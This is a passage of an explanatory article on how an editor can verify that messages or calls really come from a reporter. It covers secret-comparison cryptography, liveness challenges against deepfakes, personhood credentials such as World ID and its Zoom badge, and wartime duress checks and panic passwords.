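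The method comes from a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know whether they are equally rich without disclosing their fortunes. Suppose the reporter and the editor each type in a secret, and their computers turn the secrets into the numbers *x* and *y*, respectively. Both computers start with the same public number *g*₁ and do all the arithmetic in a system where raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards to find the exponent is infeasible.

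1. The reporter's computer picks random numbers *a*₂ and *a*₃, and the editor's picks *b*₂ and *b*₃. Each sends *g*₁ raised to its own numbers. From these, both can calculate *g*₂ = *g*₁^(*a*₂*b*₂) and *g*₃ = *g*₁^(*a*₃*b*₃).
2. Each computer hides its secret with another random number. The reporter's picks *a* and sends *P*ₐ = *g*₃^*a* and *Q*ₐ = *g*₁^*a* × *g*₂^*x*. The editor's picks *b* and sends *P*ᵦ = *g*₃^*b* and *Q*ᵦ = *g*₁^*b* × *g*₂^*y*.
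3. Together they raise *Q*ₐ/*Q*ᵦ to the power *a*₃*b*₃, each applying its own part of the exponent. The result is *R* = (*P*ₐ/*P*ᵦ) × *g*₂^(*a*₃*b*₃(*x* − *y*)).
4. Each checks whether *R* equals *P*ₐ/*P*ᵦ. If *x* = *y*, the last factor has an exponent of zero, so it equals 1 and the two sides match. If the secrets differ, the factor is a random-looking number that reveals nothing more about them.

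The computers also send zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show each side has followed the rules and reveal nothing else. The exchange takes four messages and needed about 2.4 seconds of computing in 2007.

An impostor can test only one guess each time the comparison runs. If the secret is last week's film and 20 films seem equally likely to him, his chance is one in 20, and for a word chosen at random from 2,000 it is one in 2,000. A failed comparison also alerts the reporter. Because nobody can use a recording of the exchange to test guesses later, Alexander and Goldberg can accept an ordinary English word as a secret, while CallShield needs a long key.

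The method also blocks the relay trick that defeats rotating codes. Before comparing the secrets, the software mixes each one with a session number and short codes that identify both sides' encryption keys. An interceptor has a different session with each victim, so passing messages between them produces a mismatch even when both victims typed the right word.

An impostor can ask the reporter to "remind" him of the code word. Alexander and Goldberg advise people to choose the secret in person or to send a hint that only the other person would understand. The reporter should also choose the secret herself for at least one comparison, because an impostor may propose a question whose answer he already knows.

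### Where people keep the secret

A shared secret doesn't help if the impostor can look it up. Suppose the reporter and her editor agreed on "marzipan" in their chat two years ago, and an impostor later stole the archive. The AI in the Personal Imitation Game searched old messages for the passages most relevant to the current conversation. If the editor asked a similar system for the code word, it would probably retrieve the message in which they chose it.

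The National Cybersecurity Alliance says people can share a code word through an encrypted channel and store it in a password manager. Encryption protects the word in transit, but copies may remain on both phones and in their backups. The EFF suggests that forgetful people write the word down, since a scammer is unlikely to break into their house. Paper kept at home is probably safer from a remote impostor than a chat archive, though a reporter abroad may not want to carry it.

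An AI agent with access to the reporter's phone is a different risk. It may be her own assistant, or an intruder may be controlling it.

| Method | Could an AI with only the chat archive pass? | Could an AI agent on her unlocked phone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Word agreed in person and memorised | No, unless someone later typed it | No, unless she saved it there |
| Question about a shared memory | Yes, if they wrote about it | More often, with her photos, email and calendar |
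| Calling back | No | Yes, if it can answer calls in her voice |
| Rotating code | No | Yes, if it can open the authenticator app |
| Cryptographic challenge-response | No | Yes, if it can get the app to answer |

A secure chip would stop the agent from copying a key, but the agent might still get the chip to answer a challenge. The cryptographic methods therefore work best against an eavesdropper and are weaker evidence that the reporter herself is replying. A memorised word is easy to steal once she has said it, but software would struggle to supply it before then. For a dangerous request, such as one for a source's phone number, the editor could ask for both the word and a cryptographic response.

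### When a coercer demands the secret

A coercer can make the reporter say the word, answer the question, pick up the phone or unlock the app. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because her phone gives the same answer whoever holds it. Once he has the word or the unlocked phone, he may not need her for the next check. So a correct answer doesn't show that she is present or free. For her to be able to tell her editor that someone is forcing her, they need to agree on a separate signal, such as a second word.

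## Liveness checks on video and voice calls

Liveness checks test a person's physical response to a request. They can help if an impostor has stolen a code word, or if an AI agent on a reporter's unlocked phone can answer a cryptographic challenge for her. On a video call, her editor might ask her to turn towards the window and put a hand over her mouth. She can do this at once, even if they have never agreed on a secret, but an impostor with a prepared video of her cannot, because he didn't know what the editor would ask. *DF-Captcha* (2022) sets out the principle that such requests should be easy for a person to carry out and extremely hard for software that fakes a face or voice.

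A fraud against the engineering firm Arup showed the need for such checks. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his suspicions after a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that he then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

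Police said everyone on the call except the employee was fake. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), they also said the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from YouTube material and the fake colleagues never interacted with him. If so, almost any unexpected request would have exposed the fraud.

However, impostors no longer need recordings. Face-swap software can replace a caller's face during a video call, and voice converters can do the same for speech. When the editor asks the caller to turn his head, the impostor turns his own, and the false face turns with it. A check that tests only for the right movement will let him through, because he is a living person, though not the reporter. Newer checks therefore use actions that the software reproduces badly and test for the resulting errors.

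### Passive, active and physiological checks

Passive checks analyse the picture or sound without requiring the caller to do anything. On video, they might look for a seam where the false face meets the real head, or for skin with an unnatural texture. They don't delay the caller and can run throughout a call, but they often miss fakes made with software they were not trained to detect.

*SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a passive check for phone calls. On speech reduced to telephone quality, it wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine clips and missed about 5% of synthetic ones. But the training data included speech from every generator in the test, and the paper cites earlier work in which such detectors made up to ten times as many errors on real-world recordings. The system can log a call, challenge the caller or end the call. Using a passive check to decide whom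 to challenge is sensible, because a genuine caller who is wrongly flagged then loses only a few seconds.

Active checks ask the caller to do something, such as turn their head, smile, cover part of their face or whisper a sentence. The task has to be chosen at random, as in any challenge-response check. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) suggests more unusual tasks for video calls, including folding a shirt and bouncing an object. These may be hard to fake, but they are awkward to ask of a colleague.

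Physiological checks measure things people do without thinking, such as where they look, or changes in the body, such as blood flow under the skin. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) used the fact that people look at the other person's face more when listening than when speaking. Their software estimates which point on the screen a caller is looking at and compares it with the position of the other person's face. They recorded conversations with 47 student volunteers, mostly about 11 minutes long, and made fake versions with two face-swap tools. One tool made people's gaze appear to wander more, and the other made it appear to wander less. The software classified 82% of its test material correctly. That is too low for an editor to rely on alone, but the method only requires the reporter to talk.

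### False faces and injected video

In a presentation attack on a video check, an impostor puts something false in front of a real camera, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds false video or audio into the software in place of the signal from the camera or microphone. Injected video doesn't contain the mask edges or screen glare that some checks look for.

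Different standards cover presentation attacks and injection attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), explains how to test defences against presentation attacks and excludes any attack that does not take place at the camera or other sensor. A product can therefore pass a test under this standard without any evidence that it stops injected video. Buyers who want that evidence need a test under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), which covers attacks that replace the sensor's data before the software extracts a person's features.

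Standards for detecting injection attacks are much newer. The testing company iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The international standard, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a working draft, and the same article gave 2027 as its planned publication date. In the United States, the latest revision of NIST's identity guidelines added requirements for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

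NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends combining active and passive checks, authentication of the sensor, and analysis of incoming video for signs of forgery. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a method that tries to detect software posing as a camera. It ignores the picture, so a more realistic fake would not help an impostor get past it. Cameras could also prove cryptographically that the video came from them, but experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* think this is unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras are unprotected.

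Most of these defences suit a bank that can build them into its own app. An editor on an ordinary video call cannot inspect the reporter's camera, so he has to judge from what he sees and hears.

### Early experiments with faces and voices

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) tested whether challenges make fakes easier to spot. The researchers filmed 47 people doing eight things, including turning their heads, sticking out their tongues and pressing a finger into a cheek. They then used three face-faking programs to make each person impersonate all the others, which gave about 56,000 videos in total. For the human part of the study, they taught people which errors to look for, and the 43 who passed a test rated a sample of the videos.

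The researchers report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The human raters scored 0.886 and the researchers' own software scored 0.801, while two existing deepfake detectors scored 0.50 and 0.54 on videos from the same collection.

Covering the face with a hand was the most effective challenge for the software, which scored how badly each fake had deteriorated. These videos averaged 91%, compared with 27% when people moved their heads and 13% when they did nothing special. The face-faking programs often failed to reproduce the gesture at all, and in some videos the hand vanished behind the false face.

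Challenges also lowered the scores that human raters gave genuine videos, and a flashing light led the raters to mistake some real people for fakes. The raters had an easier job than the Arup employee, because they knew that many of the videos were fake and nobody was giving them orders.

In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues applied the same idea to phone calls. They recorded 100 speakers and evaluated 20 vocal challenges, then used a voice converter to turn each speaker's recordings into imitations of the other 99. When people read a sentence normally, detection software could barely distinguish the imitations from the originals, with an AUC of 0.56. Clapping while speaking (0.51) and putting on an accent (0.57) didn't help. But the AUC rose to 0.97 when speakers cupped a hand over their mouth and to 0.98 when they talked over instrumental music.

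The ten best challenges averaged 0.887, compared with 0.744 for the whole set. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked those ten using the same recordings. A challenge can also fail because genuine callers don't do it properly. When the researchers asked people to speak while holding their nose, human judges thought only 43% had complied.

A later test measured how well people and software could judge clips together, using the ten best challenges, some normal speech, and imitations chosen to be especially convincing.

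| Who made the decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who could change their answer after seeing the software's | 79.4% |
| People, with the software overruling them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

The software's help was imperfect because people did not know when to accept it. They switched to its answer 45% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but also 30% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. Explaining the software's verdict made no significant difference. Although the software alone did best, Mittal, Jakobsson and their co-authors want people to stay in control, because a service cannot recover a call once it has hung up on someone.

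A vocal challenge typically takes a caller about six seconds, so an editor could easily ask for two or three. However, the experiment did not include commercial voice-cloning services, and the researchers say a fairer system would have to adjust for people with speech impediments.

Challenges can also go out of date quickly. Six of the nine vocal challenges in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* no longer worked against the newer voice converter in *PITCH*. *PITCH* nevertheless argues that there will always be some sound that a fake cannot reproduce faithfully, because the software does not simulate physics or the human vocal tract. Even if that is right, a defender still has to find out which sound currently works before the impostors' software improves again.

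### Challenges against newer face swaps

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested visual challenges against more recent attacks. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 in which they posed as someone else, for 108 sessions in all. The volunteers impersonated 24 people of the same gender and ethnic group as themselves. All 72 attacks were injection attacks. Half used a face-swap tool with a model already trained on the target's face, and half used a tool that needed only four photographs.

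In each session, volunteers first sat still for two seconds. The system then prompted them to perform five to nine actions in random order, each with a time limit. They had to move their heads, change their expression, cover an eye, their nose or their mouth with a hand, or do two things at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left. A passive detector, which the researchers had not trained on either face-swap tool, scored the video throughout. The challenges were meant to give the detector more revealing images.

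The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 over the challenges, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.161. Pairing each of the 36 genuine sessions with each of the 72 attacks gives 2,592 pairs. The detector rated the genuine session as more suspicious in about 316 of these pairs at rest and about 31 over the challenges.

Some of that improvement may simply come from having more video. The score at rest is based on two seconds, while the other is an average over at least five actions, and averaging smooths out errors. Firc and colleagues did not compare the challenges with an equally long period of sitting still. When they scored each kind of action separately, none came close to 0.988:

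| Action | AUC against the tool with a trained model | AUC against the tool using photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Doing two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of the differences from sitting still could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that covering part of the face, the best challenge for the software in *GOTCHA*, gave weaker evidence than sitting still against the tool that used photographs. That tool was running with a setting that keeps hands and other objects visible in front of the false face, which may explain the result, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the setting off. They also made eight comparisons of this kind without adjusting for the number, so this difference may be due to chance too.

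Response time also helped distinguish attacks from genuine sessions. For all six volunteers, attack sessions took longer to meet the system's requirements, by a median of 1.0 second (range 0.2 to 1.6 seconds). The face-swap software needs time to generate each picture, and sending it through a false camera adds to the delay. The difference was most informative when people covered part of their face, so this challenge may still be worth using even where the picture shows fewer signs of a face swap.

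On its own, the average response time in a session had an AUC of only 0.732. A reporter on slow hotel internet could easily respond a second late too, so a service would have to work out what delay is normal for its own callers. The study also excluded sessions that timed out, without counting them, so the size of the real difference is uncertain.

The complete system combined the detector's scores with a requirement to finish every action in time. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). These rates are very rough because there were so few sessions. Even if each genuine session had involved a different person, four rejections out of 36 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%. But six people supplied all 36 sessions, and all six came from the same broad ethnic group, so the study cannot show whether the system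 rejects some groups more than others.

In all three challenge experiments, a living person supplied the movements or speech behind the fake, so the results don't show how well challenges would catch a caller generated entirely by AI.

### Why most rejected callers would be genuine

Suppose a service used Firc and colleagues' complete system on 100,000 calls, 100 of them attacks. At the study's error rates, it would reject about 97 of the attacks and about 11,100 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so only about 0.9% of the rejected calls would be attacks.

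Allowing a second attempt would prevent many genuine callers from being rejected. If the two attempts were independent, only 1.2% of genuine callers would fail both, and attacks would rise to about 7% of final rejections. The service would also let through about 5.5% of attacks instead of 2.8%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because someone who fails in a dark room will probably fail there again. A code word would be a better second check for that person, since bad lighting doesn't affect it.

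The same check is much more informative for an editor who already has reason to be suspicious. Suppose the reporter calls from an unknown number and asks for a source's phone number, and the editor thinks the call is as likely to be fake as genuine. At the same error rates, a failed check would raise the probability of an attack from 50% to about 90%, and a pass would lower it to about 3%. A 3% risk may be acceptable if the caller wants to move a deadline, but it is serious if the request could expose a source.

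### What a pass shows

Passing a liveness check is evidence that the face or voice on the call belongs to a living person present at that moment, but it does not show who that person is. The challenges in the video and voice experiments need no earlier record of the caller, so a stranger showing her own face should pass them too. The editor still has to recognise the reporter, or a service has to compare the caller's face with a stored picture of the reporter.

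The evidence also applies only to the time of the check, so Gharib and colleagues require a new motion check for every signature.

Passing a liveness check also doesn't show that the reporter is free. NIST treats coercion as a separate threat from injected video and suggests, among other measures, training staff to recognise signs of distress and offering to check people's identity in person. Neither helps an editor much when the reporter is abroad. A reporter who is really on the call can turn her head, cover her mouth and whisper whatever the editor asks, so she will pass even if a coercer is standing behind her camera.

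## Personhood credentials

Any liveness check may stop working when the software that fakes faces and voices improves. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed a test based on two limits that should last longer: AI cannot convincingly pass as a person offline, and it cannot break the best cryptography. An institution could therefore check people in a process with an offline step, such as an appointment, and give each a digital credential. Holders could later prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are.

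Both limits need qualifying. The cryptography is safe only as long as nobody, human or AI, finds an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. An AI cannot turn up at an appointment, but its operator can pay a person to go.

The paper, which has 32 authors, focuses mainly on large-scale deception. It mentions a 2017 US government consultation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. With personhood credentials, a website could limit how many accounts each person has without asking for anyone's name.

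### Two requirements

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for any such system:

- Credential limits: an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The credential expires, or the holder has to show from time to time that it is still in the right hands.
- Unlinkable pseudonymity: a holder has a different pseudonym at each service. The issuer cannot trace what holders do, and services cannot use the credential to connect one person's accounts, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

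The limit applies to each issuer separately because the authors want people to have a choice of issuers. If there were only one, anyone who distrusted it would have to accept its terms or go without a credential. But a person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts at a forum that accepts them all. The authors accept this drawback because someone with three false personas can do much less damage than someone with 100.

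### Enrolment and use

Suppose a reporter gets a credential from a government office and uses it to join an online forum. In one possible design, this takes five steps:

1. Her phone creates a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. She shows the office her passport. The office checks that nobody has already used that passport number to get a credential, then marks the number as used.
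3. The office adds her public key to a list of valid keys, without recording which passport it goes with.
4. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The forum doesn't learn which one.
5. Her phone also sends a pseudonym calculated for that forum, and the forum checks whether it has seen this pseudonym before.

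The office has to be careful about what else it records. If it logs the time of her appointment and the time it added each key, anyone with both logs could work out which key is hers.

### How the pseudonym works

WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of an early white paper from the identity project World, explains how a phone can calculate such pseudonyms. It puts the holder's private key *k* and a context *c*, such as the forum's name, through a hash function:

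*n* = *H*(*k*, *c*)

The same key and context always give the same pseudonym *n*, while a different context gives one that looks unrelated.

An example with small numbers shows why this works. Each forum has a number. The holder raises it to the power of their secret, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. The reporter's secret is 27 and another member's is 58.

| Holder | Pseudonym at a gardening forum (number 2) | Pseudonym at a politics forum (number 3) |
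|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 40 | 90 |
| Other member | 47 | 4 |

If the reporter goes back to the gardening forum with a new email address and asks for a second account, her phone will calculate 40 again, and the forum can refuse. But if the two forums compare records, one has 40 and 47 and the other has 90 and 4, and the records alone don't show which numbers belong to the same person. In the toy version, the forums could try all 100 possible secrets and discover that 27 produces both 40 and 90, but a real private key is far too long for that.

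The reporter cannot get a second account by making up a new secret, because the zero-knowledge proof also shows that her phone calculated the pseudonym from the private key behind her entry on the list. A service can limit how often people do something by choosing the context. For example, to give everyone one token a month, it includes the month in the context, so each holder gets a new pseudonym each month.

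World has since changed its design. Version 4, released in April 2026, uses each pseudonym only once, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. In the current code on docs.rs, a network of computers helps calculate the pseudonyms.

None of this hides what people reveal in other ways. If the reporter uses the same email address at both forums, the forums can connect her accounts without the credential. World's early design also had a small leak, because a server that helped phones prepare their proofs could see a holder's public key and internet address together.

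### What the issuer can check

The cryptography limits each key on the list to one account per service. The issuer still has to limit each person to one key, and the 32 authors disagree about the best way to do that.

| Evidence | How it limits people to one credential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The issuer accepts each document once | Some people have several documents and others have none |
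| Social vouching | Trusted members vouch for new ones | Someone with several separate social circles may get several credentials |
| In-person events | Everyone attends at the same time, and nobody can be in two places | People have to travel, and organisers must coordinate the events |
| Biometrics | The issuer compares each newcomer's body with records of everyone already enrolled | The data are sensitive, and users have to trust the scanner |

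Modern passports are harder to forge than many identity cards because they contain a chip with signed data, which a phone can read and check. If a card has no chip, an online issuer has to rely on a photograph or video of it, and AI can fake both. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have enrolled only once. Adler and colleagues mention in-person events as one way to choose the first trusted members of a vouching network.

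Biometric systems need to be extremely accurate because they compare each newcomer with every existing member. Suppose a scanner wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons. Someone joining a system with 18 million members would match about 18 of them by accident, and the issuer would reject her as a duplicate. A large system therefore needs a feature that varies enormously between people, such as the pattern of the iris.

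### World ID

World, which uses iris scans, is the main deployment of this idea. Sam Altman, who co-founded it, also runs OpenAI, where several of the 2024 paper's authors worked. The paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

To enrol, people download an app that creates their keys, then show a QR code to an Orb, a camera device about the size of a football. The Orb checks that a human is in front of it, photographs the person's face and eyes, and converts the iris pattern into a string of digits called an iris code. A secure chip signs the code to show that it came from a genuine Orb and not from, say, an attacker's laptop (WorldDAO, *The Orb*).

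The system then compares the code with those of earlier members. Two scans of the same eye are never quite identical, so the system counts the positions where two codes differ and treats the newcomer as a duplicate if there are too few. Otherwise it adds her public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain, where any service can check proofs against it.

World originally kept a copy of every iris code for these comparisons. Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World, says in its *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) that the Orb now sends a signed and encrypted copy of the data to the person's phone and deletes its own copy within seconds, so "you alone have a copy of your personal data."

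The system still needs something to compare newcomers with. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that three outside organisations receive the iris code in encrypted form and make the comparison together, without any of them seeing the underlying data. Tools for Humanity says this method protects "fragments of numerical codes" of all Orb-verified holders. So the photographs may exist only on the holder's phone, but information derived from her irises remains elsewhere.

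World also acknowledges in its documents that users have to trust the Orb and that no such hardware is perfectly secure. Someone who gained control of an Orb's signing chip might be able to enrol people who don't exist. The list doesn't show who owns each key, so a website would find it hard to tell those entries from real ones.

In July 2026 Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. The lower figure is the relevant one because the others have an account but have never had their eyes scanned, as Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* explained a year earlier. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. An editor therefore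 can't assume that a reporter has a World ID.

### The Zoom badge

A plain World ID proof doesn't show what the holder looks like, but World has added a check on Zoom that connects the credential to a face. Zoom (2026) announced the partnership in April, and the feature became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October, as Torpey reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026).

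The check compares three pictures of the participant:

1. the photograph that the Orb took at enrolment, which is on her phone with a signature to show that nobody has altered it
2. a selfie that she takes in World's app
3. frames from her video on the Zoom call

If all three match, everyone sees a badge on her video. Her phone does the comparison, and Zoom says it receives no personal data. Hosts can make people pass the check before they join, or ask for a new one during the call. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days.

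World advertises the badge as a defence against frauds like the one at Arup, and it would probably have helped. An impostor using a face swap to look like the chief financial officer would fail the check, because the Orb photograph on his phone shows his own face. If he turned off the face swap, he would pass, but the employee would see a stranger. This is an advantage over a liveness check, which has no earlier picture to compare him with.

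Jeff John Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, goes too far in reporting that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be. Zoom claims only that a participant is human and matches their enrolment. People can use a World ID without giving a name, according to developer documentation from Worldcoin (World's former name), so the face match cannot confirm the name under the video. An impostor could join under the reporter's name, show his own face and get a badge. Her editor would notice at once, but a bank employee who had never seen her might not.

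The call also does not use the iris, because the check compares only faces. An impostor with the reporter's unlocked phone might therefore pass if he could present a convincing copy of her face to the phone's camera and in the Zoom video at the same time. That is considerably harder than fooling one camera, but injection attacks on ordinary video checks suggest it is not impossible.

It is too early to judge demand for the badge. The first firms to try it include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, but Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's digital currency, so they have a financial interest in its success. World also faces restrictions from regulators in several countries.

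### A person, but which person?

In a text chat, there is no face to match. Suppose the editor gets a message from the reporter's account asking for a source's phone number, with a valid proof of personhood attached. Either the reporter or an impostor with his own credential could have supplied that proof. If both can do it equally easily, the editor can't use the proof to determine which of them is writing. The proof also doesn't show that a human wrote the message, because the impostor can supply it and have an AI do the writing.

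Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential cannot confirm that someone is using their own likeness. They expect it to reduce impersonation indirectly, because a service that catches an impostor can ban his credential. Suppose he can write to 200 people before each ban. With credentials from three issuers, he can reach 600. If the service didn't require credentials, he could keep opening new accounts. The limit would hurt a fraudster who needs thousands of victims, but an impostor who wants one source's phone number from one editor needs only one account.

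The pseudonym could be more useful to the editor than the proof of personhood. A messaging service could store the reporter's pseudonym when she signs up and require a new proof whenever someone links a device to her account. In the toy version, the reporter would produce 40 again, while an impostor using his own credential would produce 47. This check would hinder the device-linking takeovers that the FBI and CISA described.

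This would require the service to recognise a returning holder. World's early design discouraged that because it connects a person's actions, but World now promotes a version of it. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* reports the company's claim that services can confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction, as well as doubts about World's suitability for businesses. A phishing message could still trick the reporter into approving the intruder's request herself, so WorldDAO advises users to check what they are approving before their phone creates a proof.

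### Lending, sale and theft

A pseudonym identifies a credential, and the credential's owner may let someone else use it. Adler and colleagues predict that if people can secretly lend their credentials, "authentication farms" may emerge, in which people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI. Similarly, human workers already solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for a fraction of a cent per puzzle. If credential lending spread, a credential would no longer be reliable evidence of a person behind the account.

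The paper gives three main replies, the simplest of which is expiry. If credentials last 30 days, someone who steals one at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. A shorter period would be safer, but honest holders would have to renew more often.

Another reply is re-authentication, checking that the credential is still with the person who enrolled. An issuer might ask to see the original passport again, which would stop a thief who had taken only the phone. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to do without weakening privacy. World compares a new selfie with the Orb photograph on the holder's phone, which WorldDAO describes as a way for users to verify that they are the person who enrolled.

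The limit on credentials should also reduce the number for sale and raise their price. Someone who sells her only credential from an issuer loses access to whatever she needed it for, so she should want more money for it than someone who can get another tomorrow.

These measures work best against theft. A willing seller can renew the credential when it expires and look into the camera whenever the buyer asks, so re-authentication would show only that she is still cooperating. Scarcity deters large operations much more than small ones. At a hypothetical price of $50 per credential, 10,000 accounts would cost $500,000, but an impostor trying to deceive one editor would pay $50. People who rarely use services that require a credential may also sell theirs cheaply.

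If the reporter loses her phone, the issuer should replace her credential and cancel the old one so that a thief can't use it. But an issuer that deliberately kept no record of which key was hers can't tell which credential to cancel. If it issues replacements without cancelling the old credentials, she could sell hers, report it lost and get another. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes and similar methods, and accept that some issuers may prefer imperfect recovery to storing more personal data. World's version 4 lets holders replace their keys and recover their accounts, which should help the reporter shut out a thief once she notices the theft.

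Adding a face match, as World does on Zoom, makes some of these abuses harder:

| Who is behind the message or call | Credential alone | Credential with a face match |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor with his own credential | Passes | Passes only with his own face |
| Thief with the reporter's unlocked phone | Passes until she cancels the credential | Fails unless he can fake her face |
| Someone who bought her credential | Passes | Fails unless she takes the check for him or he can fake her face |
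| Reporter with a coercer beside her | Passes | Passes |

Neither version detects coercion. A coercer can make the reporter unlock her phone, approve a proof, take a selfie and renew the credential when it expires. Every check will pass, because she is the person who enrolled. Frequent re-authentication may make her situation worse by giving the coercer a reason to keep her nearby. To warn her editor, she needs a signal the coercer can't recognise, such as a duress code or a fake credential that looks real to him.

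## Duress codes

A reporter can pass all the checks described so far while someone is forcing her to write to her editor. Supporters of duress codes conclude that only she can reveal that she is being coerced, using a prearranged signal that the coercer can't recognise.

### Security checks on wartime radio

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain set up in 1940 to support resistance in occupied Europe, gave its radio operators a duress signal. Operators put deliberate mistakes, called security checks, into the messages they sent freely. If arrested, they could hand over their code and transmit for the Germans, provided they left the checks out. London would then know they had been captured, and the Germans would have a reason to keep them alive.

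The best-known case is that of the Dutch operator Hubert Lauwers, which TracesOfWar's *England game* recounts in detail. His check was a wrong letter at a position that was a multiple of 16, and London had received 17 messages containing it before the Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. The Germans already knew that British agents used such checks, so he invented one, telling them he had to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left out the real check.

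MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received SOE's radio messages at the time, noticed the omission and passed this on. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed one agent's arrival but stayed in contact, and on the night of 27 March an agent parachuted into German hands.

*Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) drew on newly released government files to report that SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands by October 1943. The Germans were waiting for 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived. The files confirm that London ignored the missing checks, and show that the section's chief ignored serious doubts about the network as early as July 1942.

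London radioed one captured operator, "You ought to use your security checks." TracesOfWar describes a similar reminder to Han Jordaan, another captured operator, after a German sent a message in his name without his check. Jordaan then had little choice but to reveal his real check.

MI6 reportedly took missing checks more seriously than SOE's Dutch section did. According to TracesOfWar, it broke off contact with its agent Willem van der Reyden when he left out his check after his arrest in February 1942. It did the same that October, when the Germans used the radio of another captured agent, Peter Niermeyer. SOE's Dutch section was not unusually careless, though. Van Der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, cites the historian M. R. D. Foot as saying that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had taken over their radios.

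SOE had some reason to doubt the checks, because many messages arrived garbled and it was hard to tell whether a single deliberate wrong letter was missing. But SOE looked into each missing check separately, although a run of them would have been much stronger evidence. Suppose interference hid the check in 16% of Lauwers's messages, which is about the highest rate compatible with 17 correct checks in a row. One missing check would then be unremarkable, but the chance of three in a row would be only 0.4%. This assumes the messages are independent, but a nervous operator might forget the check several times in a row.

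The checks also had weaknesses that more attentive staff could not have fixed. When the Germans arrested Lauwers, he was carrying three messages he had already encoded. He sent them from captivity about a week later with the check in place, so they appeared uncoerced to London. This kind of check shows only that the sender was free when composing the message.

Prisoners could also reveal their checks. The interrogators claimed that London had betrayed the agents, citing details such as the colour of a training-room wall. One agent, Ben Ubbink, revealed his check after five days.

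Lauwers later said he had also spelled out "caught" in his messages, using deliberate false starts and the letters that signalled a change of frequency. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so nobody can confirm this. If he did, the staff who took down the letters probably treated them as errors, since nobody had told them to look there.

### What a panic password has to do

A panic password is a duress code that someone enters in place of an ordinary password. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), define it as a covert communication, over a channel the coercer can observe, that indicates an abnormal state. The service can react secretly, for example by setting off a silent alarm, or visibly, for example by claiming that its server is down.

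Clark and Hengartner make four assumptions about the coercer:

- He knows how the system works, although he doesn't know the user's passwords.
- He can see what she types, and can type it himself once she has told him.
- He can make her log in repeatedly, with a different password each time.
- He can take away her choice of which password to use first, for instance by making her write them all down and picking one at random.

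The right scheme depends on four parameters, including persistence (how long the coercer can keep control of the user) and whether the service reacts secretly, visibly or both. Another is the coercer's goal, because he may need to prevent every alarm or may need only one genuine login.

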